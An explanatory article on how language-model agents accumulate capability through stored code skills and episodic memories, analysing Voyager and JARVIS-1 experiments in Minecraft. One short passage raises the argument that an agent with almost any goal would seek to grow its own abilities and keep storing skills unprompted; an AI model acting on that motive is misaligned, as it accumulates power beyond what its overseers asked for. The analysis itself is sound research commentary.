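# Code skill libraries and episodic memory as accumulated capability in language-model agents

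## What do skill libraries and episodic memories store?

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures that a language-model agent keeps outside the model and searches when it meets a new task. An episodic memory stores records of particular past attempts, including the situation in which each took place. Both allow an agent's performance to change over time without retraining its model. The two best-known examples come from the video game Minecraft. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that writes programs for the game and saves the ones that work. Another agent, JARVIS-1, saves records of past episodes and looks them up when it plans. By 2026, commercial coding agents also kept skills, as ordinary folders of files.

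### The model and the software around it

A language model generates text in response to a prompt. Its behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. Any information it needs beyond what it learned in training must therefore be in the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. An agent that needed twenty attempts to get a furnace working yesterday will need about as many today unless its prompt includes information from yesterday's attempts.

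A language-model agent is a model run in a loop by software called the harness. The harness puts instructions, the current state of the environment and the results of earlier actions into a prompt, sends it to the model, runs any action the model's reply calls for, and adds the outcome to the next prompt. Some developers call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding" and keep "harness" for the loop itself, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader definition is more convenient here because it lets us describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

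A harness can also write files that outlast the run that produced them, and read some of them back into the prompt before the next task. This is all that "memory" means in such agents. The model's weights stay the same between runs, and only the text in the prompt changes.

### Procedures and episodes

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. Some papers use the word for a function in a programming language, others for a page of written advice, others for a folder that holds both, and a few for trained additions to the model's weights. Programs and written instructions are the forms that matter for libraries kept outside the model.

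A more exact definition comes from *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge". In Li's rendering it has four parts:

$$S = \langle C, \pi, T, R \rangle$$

$C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ is the condition for stopping, and $R$ is the interface for calling the skill, which consists of its name, inputs and outputs. For a program that smelts iron, $C$ might be "the task needs iron ingots", $\pi$ the lines of code, and $T$ the moment when five ingots are in the inventory or an error halts the program. $R$ is the name `smeltFiveRawIron` and any inputs the program takes.

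An episode lacks an interface. A typical episodic record might read, "standing in a forest with two logs and no crafting table, the agent planned to make the table first and then a wooden pickaxe, and succeeded." A model can read and imitate that record, but no other program can run it. Li uses this difference to separate skills from stored episodes. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) instead distinguishes them by content: a skill encodes how to act in situations that recur, while a record preserves what happened once. The same survey cites work that treats episodes, skills and general rules as increasingly compressed forms of experience. A program leaves out the forest and the two logs in the record above, which makes it useful in more places but risks losing a detail that mattered.

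Much of the literature borrows its vocabulary from psychology, where declarative memory holds facts and episodes and procedural memory holds rules for what to do in a given situation. *SoK* uses the distinction to explain why agents need skills. Without them, an agent has to work out every procedure afresh inside a limited context window, which uses tokens each time. A memory is episodic because of its content, however it is stored. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) confuses the two when it assigns semantic memory to the model's weights, episodic memory to vector databases and procedural memory to skills. A vector database is only a searchable store, and Voyager keeps its skill programs in one.

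Skills also overlap with tools. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a tool as exposing an operation and a skill as packaging the know-how for using operations in context, including when to act, in what order, and what tends to go wrong. Li offers a different test that is better for studying growth. A function counts as a skill in a changing library if the agent proposes it, revises it based on experience and keeps it, so the same Python function can be a tool in one system and a skill in another.

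On this view the library is part of the agent's state. Experience changes the library's contents from $\mathcal{L}_t$ at time $t$ to $\mathcal{L}_{t+1}$, and what the agent does next may depend on the difference. An admission rule determines which new entries are added, and it may be a strict test or no test. A library that people write once and never alter is the limiting case in which $\mathcal{L}_{t+1} = \mathcal{L}_t$.

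A library can soon outgrow the prompt, so the harness has to pick. The usual method is retrieval by embedding. A second, smaller model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness does this once for the description of every entry and keeps the results. When a new task arrives, it embeds the task's description too and measures how close that vector $u$ lies to each stored vector $v$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

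$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The agent then copies the few entries whose descriptions are most similar to its query into the prompt. "Get some iron ingots" should be close to "smelts five pieces of raw iron in a furnace" and far from "catches five fish". Voyager retrieves five programs at a time this way. A program with a similar description isn't necessarily useful, and an entry that is never retrieved can't help the agent.

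### A pickaxe and a program that makes one

In Minecraft, players break the cubic blocks that make up the world, collect the items the blocks drop, and combine items into other items by fixed recipes. The game sets no final objective, but its tools have an order because players often need one tool to mine the material for the next. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a pickaxe takes two sticks and three units of some material. A wooden pickaxe can break stone, a stone one can mine iron ore, and diamond ore drops items only when mined with an iron pickaxe or better.

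Wang and colleagues wrote out the whole route as a task list for one of their comparisons:

1. Mine three logs.
2. Craft a crafting table.
3. Craft a wooden pickaxe.
4. Mine eleven pieces of cobblestone.
5. Craft a stone pickaxe.
6. Craft a furnace.
7. Mine three iron ore.
8. Smelt them.
9. Craft an iron pickaxe.
10. Mine one diamond.

The quantities follow from the recipes. Three of the eleven cobblestones go into the pickaxe and eight into the furnace.

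Now suppose an agent has got as far as the iron pickaxe. It holds an item that widens what it can do, since diamonds are within reach for the first time. But each block it breaks costs the pickaxe one use, and an iron pickaxe has 251 of them. The item also exists in one world only. When Wang and colleagues wanted to test what their agent had learned, they emptied its inventory and put it into a newly generated world, and the pickaxe was gone. (Death, by contrast, cost Voyager nothing. The researchers had set the game so that the agent kept its belongings when it died, which is kinder than the game's default.)

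Suppose instead that the agent has saved a program that makes an iron pickaxe. The agent can run it repeatedly, and because the program is stored on disk outside the game, the agent can also use it to make another pickaxe in a new world. Anyone can copy the program, and other programs can call it. For example, a program for mining diamonds can begin with one line that gets an iron pickaxe, even if making the pickaxe takes many steps. Voyager's published examples have this structure. `smeltFiveRawIron` checks the inventory for a furnace, and if there is none, it calls `craftFurnace`, another program from the library.

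For these reasons, it makes sense to count the program as part of what the agent can do, and the pickaxe as something the agent owns. Capability here means the range of tasks an agent can complete from a given starting point. The same model can be started twice in the same empty world, once with the program on disk and once without. If the first run reaches iron in fewer attempts, and chance does not explain the difference, the improvement comes from the program. Anyone who counts the weights as part of the agent's capability has no good reason to exclude the program.

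However, the file does nothing until a model recognises that the task calls for it, writes the line that runs it and deals with any problems. For example, one of Voyager's saved programs, which mines a deep kind of stone, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one. In a new world, the program will fail until the agent has obtained the pickaxe some other way, and the model has to notice this. The programs also rely on basic commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, which the harness provides, so they are useful only to an agent that has the same commands.

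In the Voyager paper, Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into subgoals. They had rebuilt AutoGPT on GPT-4, the same model that writes Voyager's code. Each agent had three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, in a new world. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. Voyager, with the same library, succeeded in all twelve. Twelve attempts are few, but the gap is wide, and since both agents used the same main model and stored programs, it must come from the rest of the harness, such as how the agent checks its work.

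So the capability belongs to the model, the library and the harness together, and "the library can make a diamond pickaxe" is shorthand at best. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Skills as files

Skill libraries, which Voyager used in a game, are now common in tools for work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write and run software, both support skills as structured documents (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ContinualSkillBench*). The common format is Agent Skills, which Anthropic developed and then released as an open standard. A skill in this format is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and reference documents.

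*SkillJuror* (2026) describes how skills load in stages. The agent reads short metadata to choose a skill, then opens its main file, and then opens supporting files if the task needs them. An agent can therefore keep many skills available while most of them take up little of the prompt. The model can pick a skill from a list of descriptions itself, which is an alternative to retrieval by embedding.

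Written skills can be very plain. *mining* (2026), an entry in skills.sh, a public directory of such files, comes from an Anthropic workshop and is again about Minecraft. Its four short paragraphs cover the depth at which diamonds are most common, what the ore is called at that depth, which pickaxe to make first, and how to descend without wasting turns. One line is a warning that a game update has made older advice about depth obsolete, so a written skill can become outdated even when its text stays the same.

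The format has spread beyond code. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses the same folders for agents that control robots. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), which traces these packages back to Voyager's library, the main change is that people can now read and revise procedures that were once the private state of one agent, and pass them on to other agents and models.

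These systems differ in who decides whether the library grows. Voyager's harness adds a program every time an automatic check reports success, even if no later task will use it. The agents that Guan and colleagues tested get a turn after each task in which they may create or revise skills. In the robot study, the agent can write its own code but cannot add to or change the library of skills the researchers supplied. A library's size after a hundred tasks therefore depends partly on rules its designers wrote.

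A skill library may grow because its contents are useful, because the software makes it grow, or because the agent seeks growth. The growing library looks the same in each case. If the stored procedures are useful, later tasks should call them, and removing them should make the agent perform worse. There is also an old argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to improve its own abilities, because more ability helps it reach that goal. Such an agent would keep storing skills even when it was free to stop.

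## How does Voyager build and use its skill library?

Voyager's library grows through a fixed loop. The harness asks GPT-4 for a task, asks it again for a program that does the task, runs the program in the game, and asks a second instance of GPT-4 whether the task is done. If the answer is yes, the harness stores the program without asking GPT-4 whether it is worth keeping. The loop has no exit condition in Wang and colleagues' pseudocode.

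### From a proposed task to a stored program

The first prompt is part of what Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. It gives GPT-4 the goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and asks for one next task. It also lists the agent's inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, health, hunger, and completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds questions and answers about the game. The harness leaves most of this out early in a run. It lists nearby creatures only after the agent has completed five tasks, and includes health, hunger, and the questions and answers only after fifteen.

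The prompt also limits the choice of the next task, which should be "novel and interesting" but not too hard for the agent's current resources. It rules out building and placing things because Voyager received only text and could not see a finished building.

Suppose GPT-4 proposes crafting a stone shovel. The recipe takes one block of cobblestone and two sticks. Sticks are made from planks, which are made from logs.

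The harness first looks for stored programs that might help. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to make the shovel, and the harness embeds that suggestion and any feedback from the game. It then fetches the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings, which might include one that makes planks and one that mines cobblestone. In a test of 309 searches, the relevant program ranked first in 80.2% and in the top five in 96.5%. Retrieval looks reliable, though Wang and colleagues don't explain how they decided which program was relevant.

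Next, GPT-4 writes the code from a prompt that contains the retrieved programs, the basic commands that the harness provides, and the agent's current state. The prompt also includes instructions to write a generic function that later tasks can reuse. The function should assume little about the inventory, check for each item it needs, and collect whatever is missing.

The first shovel program fails. Messages in the game's chat report that the agent can't make sticks because it needs two more planks, and can't make the shovel because it needs two more sticks. The harness copies these messages into the next prompt along with the failed code. GPT-4's corrected program counts the sticks. If there are fewer than two, it counts the planks, and if there aren't enough of those, it mines an acacia log and cuts it into planks. Then it makes the sticks and the shovel. Coding errors are also copied into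 the next prompt. When GPT-4's code tried to craft an "acacia axe", the interpreter reported that no such item exists, and the next version made a wooden axe.

After each run, the second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded. It receives the task and the agent's state after the run, but not the program, so it can check only the outcome, often just the contents of the inventory. It returns its reasoning, a verdict and, if the task failed, advice for the next attempt. In one worked example in its prompt, a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. A program that did nothing would pass the same check if the flesh had been in the inventory before the run.

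The judge can also be too strict. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider, but they don't count such errors. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, checked the judge's verdicts by hand for a later version that received screenshots and could build. In 50 building attempts, the judge passed 20 structures, of which 18 were correct.

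Once the judge accepts the shovel, GPT-3.5 describes the program in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the program under that description's embedding. If four rounds of code fail, the harness adds the task to the failed list and requests another from the curriculum, which may propose the failed task again later.

Voyager adds a program to its library after a single run in one place, if one judge deems the run successful. It does so even if the library already has a similar program. Wang and colleagues describe no step that removes programs. One of their printed examples is labeled `smeltFiveRawIronV2`, which suggests that the agent wrote it more than once.

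*GATE* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival Minecraft agent, criticises Voyager for having no way to detect duplicate programs, while the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) counts it as a strength that new programs leave the old ones unmodified. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when developers retrain them on new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Stored programs don't degrade that way, but they can become harder to find as similar programs accumulate.

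### Novelty as the source of tasks

Wang and colleagues call the curriculum "an in-context form of *novelty search*". Novelty search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a computer generates many candidate solutions, selects some, and varies those to get the next generation. The usual rule selects the candidates that come closest to a goal. Novelty search instead selects the ones that behave least like anything seen before. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and scores a new behaviour $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar ones, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

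$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

The researcher has to choose the distance measure $d$. For robots in a maze, $d$ might be the distance between two robots' final positions, so that a robot scores well by reaching a spot that no earlier robot reached. This can work better than rewarding progress towards the exit, because the route to the exit may first lead away from it.

In Voyager, the list of completed tasks replaces the archive, and GPT-4's judgement of what would be "novel and interesting" replaces $d$. "In-context" means that this all happens in the text of a prompt, without computing a score. Wang and colleagues set the randomness of the model's output slightly above zero for the curriculum, to get more varied tasks, and to zero everywhere else.

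The comparison is loose because the same prompt also calls for better tools and for tasks within the agent's reach, so novelty is only part of what GPT-4 optimises for. GPT-4's training data also included text about Minecraft. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, points out that a human newcomer has to learn that zombies drop rotten flesh, whereas GPT-4 had this information before the game began. Some of Voyager's exploration is therefore better described as working through things already covered in GPT-4's training.

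Researchers wrote Voyager's goal into its prompt. Smyth and Suglia changed that goal to building as many diverse things as possible, removed the ban on building and added the screenshots. Their agent then built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations. The agent pursued the goal in its prompt, and the library grew as a by-product. Neither experiment tests whether GPT-4 would collect skills without being told to explore.

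### How much of the progress comes from the library?

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations, each a round of writing and running code. They report that Voyager found 63 unique items, and their lists for the three runs contain 63, 58 and 67. The lists for AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, contain 11, 22 and 25. The simpler methods ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds written reflection on failures, never found more than five. The 2023 paper reports that Voyager found 3.3 times as many items, and the 2024 journal version reports 3.1 times as many.

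The item count is a rough measure of skill. Oak, birch and spruce planks count as three items, though one stored program can make all of them. The run with the most items also crossed the most kinds of terrain, twelve compared with eight and five in the other runs. The level of tool reached is a better measure because each level depends on the one before. The table gives the average number of iterations to reach each level, with the spread after the ± sign and the number of successful runs in brackets.

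| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| Reflexion | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager without library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

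The paper's abstract gives a figure of "up to 15.3× faster" for reaching milestones. This figure comes from the wooden level, which AutoGPT reaches in 92 iterations and Voyager in 6. But Voyager without its library needs only 7, which is still 13 times as fast as AutoGPT, and it reaches the stone level slightly sooner than the full system. This is expected, because the library starts empty and can hold only a few programs by the sixth iteration. The fast start must come from what the two versions share and AutoGPT lacks, especially the curriculum and the judge.

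The library might help only at later tool levels, and the table has some signs of this. Reaching iron takes 21 iterations with the library and 29 without, though the spreads overlap. Only one of the six runs reached diamond tools, and it had the library. This is very thin evidence, because even if the library made no difference, there would be an even chance that the successful run was one of the three that had it. The three failures without the library don't show that it is necessary either, since an agent that reaches diamond 60% of the time would still fail three runs in a row about one time in sixteen.

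Luo and colleagues reran Voyager, and it got diamond tools in two of three runs, after about 126 iterations. Their own agent, GATE, got them in all three runs with its library switched off, after about 125 iterations, so a library isn't necessary for reaching the diamond level. With the library switched on, GATE got them in all three runs after about 29 iterations, with a spread of only 2. Even with three runs, a gap that wide is hard to attribute to luck. This result supports the general idea of a library better than Voyager's own table does, but Luo and colleagues were testing their own design, which merges similar programs and tracks which programs call which.

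The results also depend on the model and on who runs the experiment. Smyth and Suglia ran the original system with GPT-4o, a newer model, and minimal changes to the prompts. The system took 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, and one of three runs didn't reach iron within the 30-iteration limit. They suspect the prompts suited the older model. The re-run by Luo and colleagues took 48 iterations to reach iron. For comparison, Voyager with and without its library differed by 8 iterations at that level.

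The samples are small partly because GPT-4 cost fifteen times as much as GPT-3.5 at the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) used cheaper models when they reproduced Voyager in *Odyssey*, because they estimated that GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars per experiment.

### The same library in a new world

The new-world test is more informative about the library because the library is full from the start. The agent began with an empty inventory and faced four unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4, instead of the curriculum, broke each task into subgoals, and the agent had 50 iterations. The code that Wang and colleagues released works the same way. A user loads a saved library, asks for a list of subgoals, and reruns that step if the list makes no sense.

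| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all twelve runs with the library and in eleven of twelve without it, but one failure is too few to show a difference in success rates. The difference in speed is more convincing, with Voyager averaging 19 iterations over the four tasks with the library and about 30 without it. It was faster with the library on every task, though if each result were a coin toss, all four would agree one time in eight. The gap is clearest for the compass and least clear for the lava bucket, where the spreads overlap.

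With a limit of 50 iterations, the stored programs added almost nothing to the range of tasks that Voyager could complete, because GPT-4 could nearly always write what it needed from scratch. At a limit of 25, the average run would have finished every task with the library and none without it. The time the library saves therefore lets the agent complete more tasks when time is short, as it usually is in practice.

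With the borrowed library, AutoGPT went from no successes to four out of twelve, while Voyager managed eleven with no library at all. In this test, the rest of Voyager's harness contributed much more than the library. One likely reason is that the rebuilt AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error, even if it had produced nothing. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the competing agents, which were built for text tasks, to Minecraft themselves, and someone else might have adapted them better.

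Luo and colleagues repeated this experiment too. Voyager succeeded in ten of their twelve runs, with most of the difficulty coming from the lava bucket task. GATE succeeded nine times without its library and twelve times with it. As before, the agent completed most of the tasks without stored programs, and the library made it faster overall, by a factor of 1.8 by their figures.

### Taking the other parts away

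Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager one at a time and counted the items each version found. Replacing the curriculum with a random one caused the largest drop, 93% fewer items. The random curriculum picked each task at random from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. Random selection often assigns a diamond sword to an agent that doesn't have a pickaxe yet, and the agent fails in all four of its rounds.

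The ten-step route to a diamond, used as a fixed list of tasks, also did worse than the automatic curriculum. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers counted distinct items, so even an agent that followed the short list perfectly would score low.

Removing the judge reduced the number of items the agent discovered by 73%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, cites this figure as a sign that the acceptance test affects what an agent learns to reuse. That may well be true, but without the judge the agent also couldn't tell when to stop, so it went through four rounds of code on every task, even if the first had worked. At that rate, 160 iterations cover only forty tasks. Some of the 73% drop must come from these wasted rounds, and the published results don't separate their effect from that of storing bad programs.

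Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing code also did great damage. The original found 5.7 times as many items.

Without the skill library, Voyager kept up with the full version for a while, then levelled off later in the run. Wang and colleagues show this as a curve of items and give no percentage. This fits the tool table, where the two versions are level at first and drift apart afterwards. It also fits their explanation that later programs build on earlier ones, but it doesn't prove it, because the curve doesn't show which stored programs the agent called.

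How well Voyager works depends on the model it runs on. *MindForge* (2024), a study of Minecraft agents that help each other, tested Voyager on three small open-weight models and found that it struggled even with basic tasks. With Mistral-7B, it couldn't collect dirt because the model was wrong about which tools it needed, and the judge didn't help it recover. A judge that runs on the same weak model may easily share its mistakes, and then no skills are added to the library.

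### What later systems changed

Liu and colleagues kept the skill library but did not have the agent add to it. Their agent starts with 40 basic commands and 183 larger programs, and runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained further on questions about Minecraft. If the agent calls `mineDiamond` without an iron pickaxe, the program automatically calls `craftIronPickaxe`. In 120 test runs, the library's programs obtained a diamond within ten minutes 92.5% of the time. Without the library, the model could hardly write a program that ran at all. Stored programs can therefore let a weak model succeed where it would otherwise fail, even if the agent added none of them. They rarely made that difference for GPT-4.

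Stronger models need less help. *Orak* (2025), a video-game benchmark, scores Minecraft agents by how many of eight target items they craft. OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet all made a diamond pickaxe with an agent that manages skills. GPT-4o scored 71 out of 100 with the skill-managing agent and 50 with one that reflected on its failures and planned ahead. The two agents differ in more than storage, so the 21-point gap is at most weak evidence of what a library adds. Controlled tests of other systems have since examined that more directly.

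Other systems use different rules for adding skills. OS-Copilot, a general computer-use agent described in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, searches its library first and writes a new skill only if it finds nothing suitable. In ASPIRE, a robot system covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, several coding agents contribute to one shared library. A fresh verifier agent must reproduce a success on the original task before the program is added, which guards against the lucky or mistaken verdicts that Voyager's single check lets through. GATE adds only tools that the agent used in a correct solution, and it periodically deletes rarely used ones. In its Minecraft runs, though, GATE had reached every tool level before the first deletion was due.

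Commercial coding agents have also adopted the idea, storing skills as folders of instructions. Three years after Voyager, people still wrote most of these skills by hand. *EvoSkill* (2026) presents a system meant to automate this work by examining an agent's failures and writing or revising skills in the same format.

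## How does JARVIS-1 use its memory of past episodes?

JARVIS-1 (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) stores each plan that worked, together with the task and a record of the situation. When a new task arrives, it copies the most relevant plans into the prompt. A language model then has to write a new plan every time, because JARVIS-1 can't run its stored plans the way Voyager runs its stored code.

### From a task to a stored episode

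JARVIS-1 splits its work between a planner and a controller. The planner is a GPT model that writes a list of short-term goals, such as mining three logs and then crafting twelve planks. For the mining goals, a separate neural network called STEVE-1 controls the keyboard and mouse based on what is on the screen. Crafting and smelting are single commands that the game environment carries out directly.

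The plan looks like a Python function, but the harness never runs it. One line is `mine(obj = {"log":3}, tool = None)`, followed by the comment "chop down trees to mine logs". The harness prompts the model to extract the action, object, quantity and tool from each line, and the comment becomes the controller's instruction.

The planner can't take images as input, so the harness describes the screen in words. MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a piece of text matches a Minecraft scene, compares the current view with about 1,000 pieces of text about the game. The harness adds the good matches to the prompt, along with sentences about the agent's inventory and location.

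Before acting, the planner checks its plan by working out what the inventory would contain after each step. In one example, a plan for a wooden axe fails this check because it has no step for making a crafting table. If a step fails in the game, the planner explains the failure (for instance, that it couldn't mine iron ore because it had no stone pickaxe) and writes a new plan.

When a plan succeeds, the harness adds an entry to memory containing the task, the state and the plan. The state includes an image of the agent's view, its inventory and its location. The plan is the sequence of goals the agent actually carried out. The harness adds no entry for a failed attempt, but if the agent recovers and finishes the task, the harness stores the corrected plan.

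Wang and colleagues describe the stored state in their main text as the situation when the agent made the plan, but in their appendix as the situation when the agent completed the task. The difference matters for a task like mining diamonds, which starts on the surface and ends deep underground. An agent given a new task in a forest would have trouble recognising a relevant episode from a picture of a mine.

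### How the agent finds a relevant episode

Suppose the task is to craft an enchanting table, starting with an empty inventory. The model works backwards from the table to the book, diamonds and obsidian it requires. It can continue backwards from those, up to a fixed depth. When it reaches a sub-goal that the memory covers, the harness combines that sub-goal with the agent's current view to form a query.

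The search then has two stages. CLIP, a model that turns both text and images into vectors, embeds the text of the query and the task description of every entry. The harness keeps the entries whose similarity to the query is above a threshold. It ranks these by how closely their stored views match the current one:

$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \propto \text{CLIP}_v(s_z)^\top\, \text{CLIP}_v(s_x)$$

Here $x$ is the current task, $z$ is a memory entry, $s_x$ is the current view and $s_z$ is the view stored with the entry. $\text{CLIP}_v$ turns a view into a vector, and $\top$ marks a dot product, which ranks vectors of equal length in the same order as the cosine does. The left side is the probability that the retrieval model, labelled $\eta$, retrieves $z$ for $x$. It is proportional ($\propto$) to the right side, so an entry with a larger dot product ranks higher.

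Wang and colleagues describe planning with these entries by a second formula, which in simpler notation is:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, P(y \mid x, z_i)$$

Here $y$ is a plan, and $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the $k$ highest-ranked entries. $P(y \mid x, z_i)$ is the probability of the planner writing that plan given the task and entry $z_i$. The weight $w_i$ is the retrieval probability from the first formula, so better matches count for more. The formula comes from retrieval-augmented generation, a general method of looking up documents and adding them to a prompt. It fits JARVIS-1 only loosely because, taken literally, it means the planner considers each entry separately and averages the results. JARVIS-1 instead puts the retrieved plans in its prompt as reference material, and the planner can use any part of them.

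The text filter removes episodes about unrelated tasks, even if their surroundings look just like the agent's. The visual ranking then chooses between different ways of doing the same task. For example, a player can make a bed with wool from sheep, with string from spiders, or by trading with villagers. If the memory holds several bed episodes, an agent that sees sheep should get the one with sheep in it.

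### How the memory fills up

JARVIS-1 fills most of its memory in a learning stage before the tests. In each round, the harness asks the model to select tasks from a pool based on what the agent can do so far. Wang and colleagues call this self-instruct, although the researchers supplied the pool. The harness gives the selected tasks to several copies of the agent, which play in separate worlds and share one memory. The next round begins when all the copies have finished, and the rounds continue until the memory reaches a set capacity.

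The designers of JARVIS-1 decided that its memory would grow and when it would stop. The model influences which experiences go in by choosing tasks, but it doesn't decide whether a successful plan is worth keeping. Wang and colleagues describe no check for whether a new entry adds anything to the existing ones.

The project's web page, *JARVIS-1*, follows one task through three epochs. An epoch is one pass through every task in the pool, whether or not the agent succeeds. The task is to make shears, which takes two iron ingots:

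- In epoch 1, the plan smelts iron without ever making a furnace.
- In epoch 2, it includes a furnace, but the agent sometimes runs out of fuel.
- In epoch 3, it starts with four logs instead of three, so that one is left over as fuel. It also collects all eleven cobblestones in one go, where the previous plan made two trips.

The first plan can't have worked as written, so the furnace must have come from somewhere else. The agent may have corrected the plan during play and stored the corrected version, or it may have retrieved a plan for another item that uses a furnace. The page doesn't identify the entries in the prompt, so the example shows that the plans got better but not which memories led to the improvement.

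After four epochs, the memory held 425 successful episodes. If every task ran once per epoch, each could add at most four episodes, so the memory must cover at least 107 different tasks. Counting entries therefore overstates the range of things the agent has learned to do. For example, four episodes of making a chest may be useful in four kinds of terrain, but they cover only one task.

### What the tests found

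Wang and colleagues say they tested JARVIS-1 on over 200 tasks, although their list of task groups adds up to 190. They ran nearly every task at least 30 times in different worlds, and the task of obtaining a diamond 728 times. The Voyager experiments had three runs per condition, so JARVIS-1's results depend much less on luck.

The settings were gentle, with no hostile monsters and constant daylight, and the agent kept its belongings when it died. Outside the wood tasks, it nearly always started with an iron axe. An axe speeds up chopping wood but can't replace a pickaxe, so the agent couldn't use it to skip the wooden and stone pickaxes.

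One of the comparison agents was DEPS, introduced in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023). DEPS also has a language model write a plan and revise it after failures, but it keeps no memory between tasks. The table gives the average success rate for some of the task groups. "GPT" is a plain language-model planner.

| Task group | GPT | DEPS | JARVIS-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 27.3% | 80.2% | 88.8% |
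| Stone | 20.2% | 69.3% | 88.7% |
| Iron | 3.3% | 16.9% | 34.6% |
| Gold | 0% | 2.20% | 6.85% |
| Diamond | 0% | 2.42% | 8.99% |
| Redstone | 1.0% | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| Food | 9.4% | 22.9% | 46.8% |

JARVIS-1 did better than DEPS in every group, and its relative advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. In the diamond group, it succeeded nearly four times as often. It usually needed two or three rounds of replanning to get a workable plan, compared with more than six for DEPS.

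Wang and colleagues credit this advantage to the agent's "extensive experience", but the comparison with DEPS can't establish that because the agents differ in other ways. JARVIS-1 also checks its plans before acting and gets descriptions of what is on the screen, while DEPS has a trained component that orders sub-goals by how long they should take. Wang and colleagues don't say whether both agents used the same controller, whereas *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* kept the controller the same in its own comparisons. They also report elsewhere that DEPS obtains diamonds about 0.59% of the time, without explaining why this is so much lower than the result in their table.

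Wang and colleagues ran a better test by removing the memory from JARVIS-1 itself, then testing the agent with increasingly large memories from successive stages of learning. Success rates rose for all the key items they examined, from early tools to the diamond level. Since the rest of the agent stayed the same, this is good evidence that the stored episodes help.

The result is weaker evidence that past episodes help with new tasks. The agent had already attempted every task in the pool four times, and the tests drew on the same sets of tasks. The worlds were different, but the memory might well have contained a successful plan for the exact item being tested. Voyager's new-world test was stricter in this respect because it used unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues do report some transfer between tasks, such as episodes about making a diamond pickaxe helping with a diamond axe, and vice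 versa. However, those two tasks need almost the same materials.

The JARVIS-1 paper also compares three ways of searching the memory. Searching with only the text of the task worked worst, and reasoning backwards to sub-goals before searching improved the results. The full method, which also uses the image and the agent's inventory and location, worked best. Because it adds all three at once, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the image from the benefit of knowing what the agent is carrying.

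JARVIS-1 was about equally successful with ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the choice of language model mattered less than it did for Voyager. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory can make up for a weaker model. That's possible, but a simpler explanation is that the controller limited both models' scores. They also found that the controller was often the bottleneck in diamond tasks because it couldn't reliably carry out the planner's instructions. If both models write adequate plans and the controller fails to follow them, the two will get similar scores with or without a memory. The planner's job is also easier than writing a working program, which GPT-3.5 did so badly in Voyager.

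Other researchers can't easily repeat the learning stage. The project's instructions, which ecosyste.ms' *JARVIS-1* entry reproduced in May 2025, still listed the code for growing the memory as unreleased. The public version of the memory also lacked the stored situations needed for visual retrieval.

### Does the agent improve during a longer game?

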